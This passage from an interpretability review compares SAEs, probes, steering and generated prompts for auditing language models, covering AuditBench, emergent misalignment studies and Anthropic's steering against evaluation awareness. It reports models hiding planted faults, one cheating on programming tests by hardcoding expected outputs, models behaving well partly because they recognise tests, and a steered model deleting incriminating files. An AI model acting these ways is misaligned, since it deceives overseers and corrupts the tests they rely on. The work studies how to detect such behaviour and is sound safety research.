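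The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent ran 16 times on each model with each tool. The table gives the overall success rates for some conditions.

| Extra tool | Uses the model's internals | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
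| None | No | 35.5 |
| Having the model continue raw text | No | 58.0 |
| Having the model write the user's next message | No | 53.2 |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | No | 51.6 |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3 |

In the three best conditions, a second language model generated a varied set of prompts for the agent. Without those prompts, the same three techniques did no better than chatting.

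Steering towards honesty made the agent worse because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. A second steering vector, built from prompts that tend to elicit confessions, was one of the two strongest tools that used the model's internals. It beat plain chatting on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

SAEs helped little on any type of model. The SAE tool ran 50 general prompts, listed the 50 most active features at each token, and discarded tokens whose features had no common theme. Sheshadri and colleagues describe one case where it did help, with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs when it could only chat with the model. With the SAE tool, it saw features for AI governance and for criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 runs. Supporters hope discovery will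 work this way, but the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 runs with each of three other tools, two of which didn't use the model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues had also used this model while developing the tools, so even the result of 8 runs may overstate how well the SAE tool works.

In another case, a model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The SAE revealed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is closely related to the cheating. The agent responded by asking generic questions about puzzles and code and failed to identify the behaviour. A better investigator might have made the connection, so the SAE's poor result may be partly due to the agent.

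The benchmark includes no linear probe for the hidden behaviours, since an auditor would have to know a behaviour to label examples of it. This supports the argument for using SAEs for discovery, but the tools that performed best were also discovery tools. Generating hundreds of varied prompts and reading the answers requires no labels either, so SAEs should be compared with that method as well as with probes.

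### Models that give themselves away

Tools that use only outputs may have done well because the planted faults were easy to expose. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers planted biases in clinical models and had an agent look for them. The more often a model mentioned its bias, the more often the agent found it without using internals (correlation 0.79). *Pando* (2026) describes a related problem. If good questions are enough to expose a model's behaviour, a tool that reads its internals may seem useful only because it prompted better questions.

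*Pando* therefore varies whether the model explains itself truthfully, falsely or not at all. When explanations were truthful, prompting did at least as well as every method that used the model's internals. For the other two cases, *Pando* highlights a gradient-based method, which is neither a probe nor an SAE.

In AuditBench, the advantage of using internals shrank as models became better at hiding their behaviour. Among models that had learned their behaviour from documents, tools that used internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% after the milder training against confession, but lowered it by 3.5 percentage points after the stronger training. These tools may have relied on the same leaks as the prompts did.

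All these results come from faults that researchers planted by brief, narrow training, which can leave unusually clear traces in the activations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that the results can depend heavily on how researchers trained the model, and that nobody knows how well they carry over to faults that arise naturally.

### Emergent misalignment found two ways

Emergent misalignment is a better test in one respect, because nobody deliberately planted the broad misbehaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. They found the behaviour by reading outputs, which left open why training on insecure code had affected the model's answers to unrelated questions.

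Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, investigated this with an SAE of 2.1 million features, trained on the activations that GPT-4o computes for ordinary text. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Run the original model and the badly trained one on 44 prompts likely to reveal misalignment, and rank the features by how much their average activation rose.
2. Steer the original model with each of the top 1,000.
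3. Keep the ten that cause the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of the answers coherent.
4. Read the texts on which those ten are most active, and name them.

The strongest of the ten is active on the speech of morally dubious characters, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original model produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the models trained on bad advice suppressed such answers. Several of the others respond to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned many characters from its original training texts, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with their other habits.

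A researcher who had trained a probe for insecure code would not have found this, because the explanation involves a concept that isn't in the training task. Wang and colleagues say the SAE was a faster way to find it than simpler methods based on directions. However, reading transcripts could have suggested the same idea, because a "bad boy" persona appeared in the written reasoning of some reasoning models that had been rewarded for bad answers.

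In the same year, Soligo and colleagues used labelled answers to find a direction for misalignment. According to Wang and colleagues, this direction was the difference between a misaligned model's average activations on its misaligned answers and on its aligned ones. Adding it made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it made many different misaligned models better behaved. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) builds similar directions from 50 pairs of answers, but cautions that these directions may also encode the answers' content or style.

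Other researchers have used directions without sorting the answers. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) subtracts the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same prompts, then tests whether adding the difference causes misbehaviour in other areas.

| Approach | What the researchers needed beforehand | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, Wang and colleagues | Both models, prompts that reveal the problem, a way to grade answers | Ten named features with different effects |
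| Difference in averages, Soligo and colleagues | A misaligned model, answers sorted into good and bad | One direction that works across models |
| Difference between models, *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* | Both models, a set of prompts | A direction with no name |

The first two approaches required much the same knowledge. Wang and colleagues labelled no activations, but they used the graded answers to choose ten features out of 1,000, so the SAE did not find the problem by itself. They acknowledge that the case was fairly easy, both for this reason and because the bad training was short and narrow enough for the misalignment to stand out.

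Wang and colleagues also tried the first step with only the bad training data, without the prompts that reveal misalignment. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 features that had risen most. This is closer to discovering an unknown problem, but somebody who didn't know about the problem would have had to pick those four from the list of 100, and the label "sarcasm" doesn't suggest a reason to stop a release. The researchers say they don't know how they would establish a feature's causal role without knowing which behaviour to measure.

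The SAE did give a more detailed picture. Steering with the toxic persona feature led the model to recommend crimes but not to state more falsehoods, while steering with one of the sarcasm features did lead it to state falsehoods. Soligo and colleagues also found directions for particular kinds of misalignment, but they had to specify each kind first.

### What the persona feature predicted

Wang and colleagues chose the ten features partly by their effect on 44 prompts and measured that effect on the same prompts, so the reported effects are probably somewhat inflated. Tests on other models are better evidence. When only 5% of the training data was bad, the toxic persona feature was substantially more active, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. In their experiments, misbehaviour appeared once bad data made up 25% of the training data for health advice and 75% for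 code.

The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on programming tests. This model again scored 0% on the main test, although other tests showed that it had become more deceptive. Nobody had selected the feature to detect this kind of change, which makes this the more impressive result. A direction from labelled answers might have given the same warnings, since monitoring a known feature amounts to running a probe.

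*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) adds a useful control to the search by also training a model on good data from the same subject and subtracting the changes that appear in both models. A feature for medical vocabulary would rise in both and cancel out. The researchers still select by hand from the top 200 features for each subject.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested the persona explanation with labelled contrasts instead. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing them as cautious. Since the answer was identical, it could not have caused the difference in activations. Nadaf did this for four unrelated subjects, before any bad training, and found that the resulting directions overlapped about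 657 times as much as random ones would.

He then removed those directions from the activations throughout a run of bad training. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

This is stronger evidence than steering a finished model, because Nadaf fixed the directions before the misalignment existed. It still doesn't isolate the broad problem, since removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, which left it no bad advice to generalize from. All the results come from one model. But somebody who has already thought of the concept of a persona can evidently test it without training an SAE.

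### Steering against evaluation awareness

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic gave it 100 invented scenarios with an opportunity to do something unethical. According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the model never did so, but over 80% of the time it said that it seemed to be in a test.

To find out whether the model's good behaviour depended on recognising the tests, the researchers tried to suppress this recognition with 14 vectors. They found four by training an SAE on the model's middle layer and comparing an early version of the model with the final one. Features for fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text, and "Rationalism and AI safety" had become more active on tests of misalignment. The researchers picked six more features by less systematic methods, such as looking at what was active when the model mentioned being tested. The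 last four vectors came from pairs of prompts. One was the difference between the activations at the last token of "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

Subtracting any of the 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often. Subtracting some of them also made it misbehave, in at most 8–9% of the scenarios. Subtracting ten randomly chosen SAE features, scaled to the same length as the other features, reduced the mentions less and caused no misbehaviour. This is good evidence that the effect depends on which direction the researchers subtract. The evidence applies most directly to the SAE features, because Anthropic did not scale the four vectors from prompt pairs to that length.

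Google DeepMind's team cites the rise from 0% to roughly 8% as a case of interpretability repairing a safety test that had stopped working. That reasonably describes the experiment's purpose, but the 8% is the highest result from 14 vectors, most of which gave between 0 and 5%, and Anthropic had tuned the steering strength to make effects visible. It therefore isn't the model's true rate of misbehaviour. The vectors might also carry information about ethics, not only about tests, or steering might have impaired the model's reasoning. In one scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should, which Anthropic says is unusual for misbehaviour that arises naturally.

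Steering had less effect in other tests. It produced misbehaviour in one or a few of 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, and in none of the scenarios about financial crime. Even with the most effective vectors, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the original scenarios and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios. Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, which seems right for the original scenarios.

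### What the sparse features added

The model repeatedly said it was being evaluated, so Anthropic didn't need an SAE to suspect evaluation awareness. Steering didn't require an SAE either, since vectors made from a pair of short sentences also worked. In longer automated audits, the two vectors that increased several kinds of concerning behaviour were an SAE feature for fake content and a sentence-pair vector for the difference between fictional and real scenarios.

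The SAE was more useful for showing what had changed during training. In the main set of scenarios, the features for fake content became more active on the prompts, before the model had written anything, so they weren't just responding to the model saying it was in a test. And few people would have thought to train a probe for the Rationalist movement, the online community where much discussion of AI safety takes place.

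Anthropic also tested whether the features mattered without steering. It used the four features from the comparison to predict which of 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model would be misaligned. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the predictions were only slightly better than chance. Steering had shown that these directions could influence behaviour, but the 8–9% alone would have made the features look much more important. This result suggests that natural variation in them accounts for only a small part of the behaviour.

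The result also didn't fully carry over to the next model. Tim Hua, a researcher who works on the same problem, describes a similar experiment with Claude Opus 4.5 in *Tim Hua's Shortform*. Steering again reduced how often the model mentioned tests, but had little effect on how often it misbehaved. Hua notes that Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the tests and had stopped doing so for Opus 4.5. He guesses that the newer model's good behavior therefore depended less on recognizing that it was being tested. He would still like Anthropic to steer until the mentions disappear. A commenter replies that this might stop the model from mentioning tests without removing their influence on it.

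By 2026, Anthropic was using SAEs more routinely. *Section 4b*, a set of third-party notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated system that sampled transcripts from training and monitored features for reward hacking, deception, evaluation awareness and distress. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same notes, says that Anthropic used gradients to identify the features with a causal effect. Anthropic also reportedly used a linear probe to estimate how often its Mythos model recognised a test. This division of work is sensible because somebody reading the transcript can catch a feature's false alarm, whereas the accuracy of an estimated rate depends on the probe.

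### Confirming a discovery on fresh data

Searching through many features produces many false leads, but a second test can remove most of them. Suppose 1,000 features become more active after training, and ten of them contribute to a problem. If a steering test passes 80% of those ten and 5% of the others, about 58 features pass, but only 8 of them (14%) contribute to the problem. Applying a second test with the same error rates to those 58 leaves about 9 features, of which about 6 (72%) contribute.

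The improvement depends on the two tests having different errors. If both use only prompts about crime, for example, a feature for crime could pass both even if it has nothing to do with misalignment.

A researcher who starts with one plausible concept needs this less. If the chance that the concept matters is one half, passing a single test with the same error rates raises it to 94%. When the problem is already known, a direct test with a probe or a steering vector is usually better, and an SAE is mostly useful for exposing shortcuts in the data, as with the question marks in the study of harmful requests. When nobody knows what the concept is, discovery followed by a test is better than either alone.

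Researchers also need to run the whole procedure on random candidates, because a strict filter can make a poor source of candidates look good. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) does this for an SAE that breaks steering vectors into 16 parts. The paper replaces the parts with 16 randomly chosen steering vectors, then names and filters them in the same way. Across all the models and layers tested, 36 of the SAE's candidates passed the filter, compared with 13 of the random ones. The SAE was clearly the better source, but random candidates passed in seven settings and beat the usual baseline in five of them, so part of the final score came from the filter.

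How researchers score the confirmation also matters. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) uses vectors for evaluation awareness as probes on a separate dataset, which is the right kind of check, but its main chart plots the distance between the AUROC and 0.5. On that scale, a vector that scores 0.1 looks as good as one that scores 0.9, even though it has failed on the new data by ranking the prompts the wrong way round.

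All this takes a lot of compute and work. Wang and colleagues had to train a very large SAE, and steering with 1,000 features on 44 prompts requires generating and grading at least 44,000 answers, before adjusting any steering strengths. Sheshadri and colleagues needed several rounds of filtering before an agent could use the output of their SAE at all. Researchers then need new labelled examples to confirm what they found, and they could also use those examples to train a probe.

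The remaining difficulty, which more money would not solve, is that a causal test needs a behaviour to measure. For emergent misalignment, the researchers had a grader that recognised malicious answers. If a feature rises during training and nobody can say what harm it might do, researchers can only read the texts that activate it, guess at the harm, and try prompts that might bring it out. Generated prompts did best in AuditBench without any SAE, so they are an easy place to start. They are less likely to help with a fault that appears only in situations nobody thinks to describe, and none of the experiments so far has tested an SAE on an unplanted fault of that kind.
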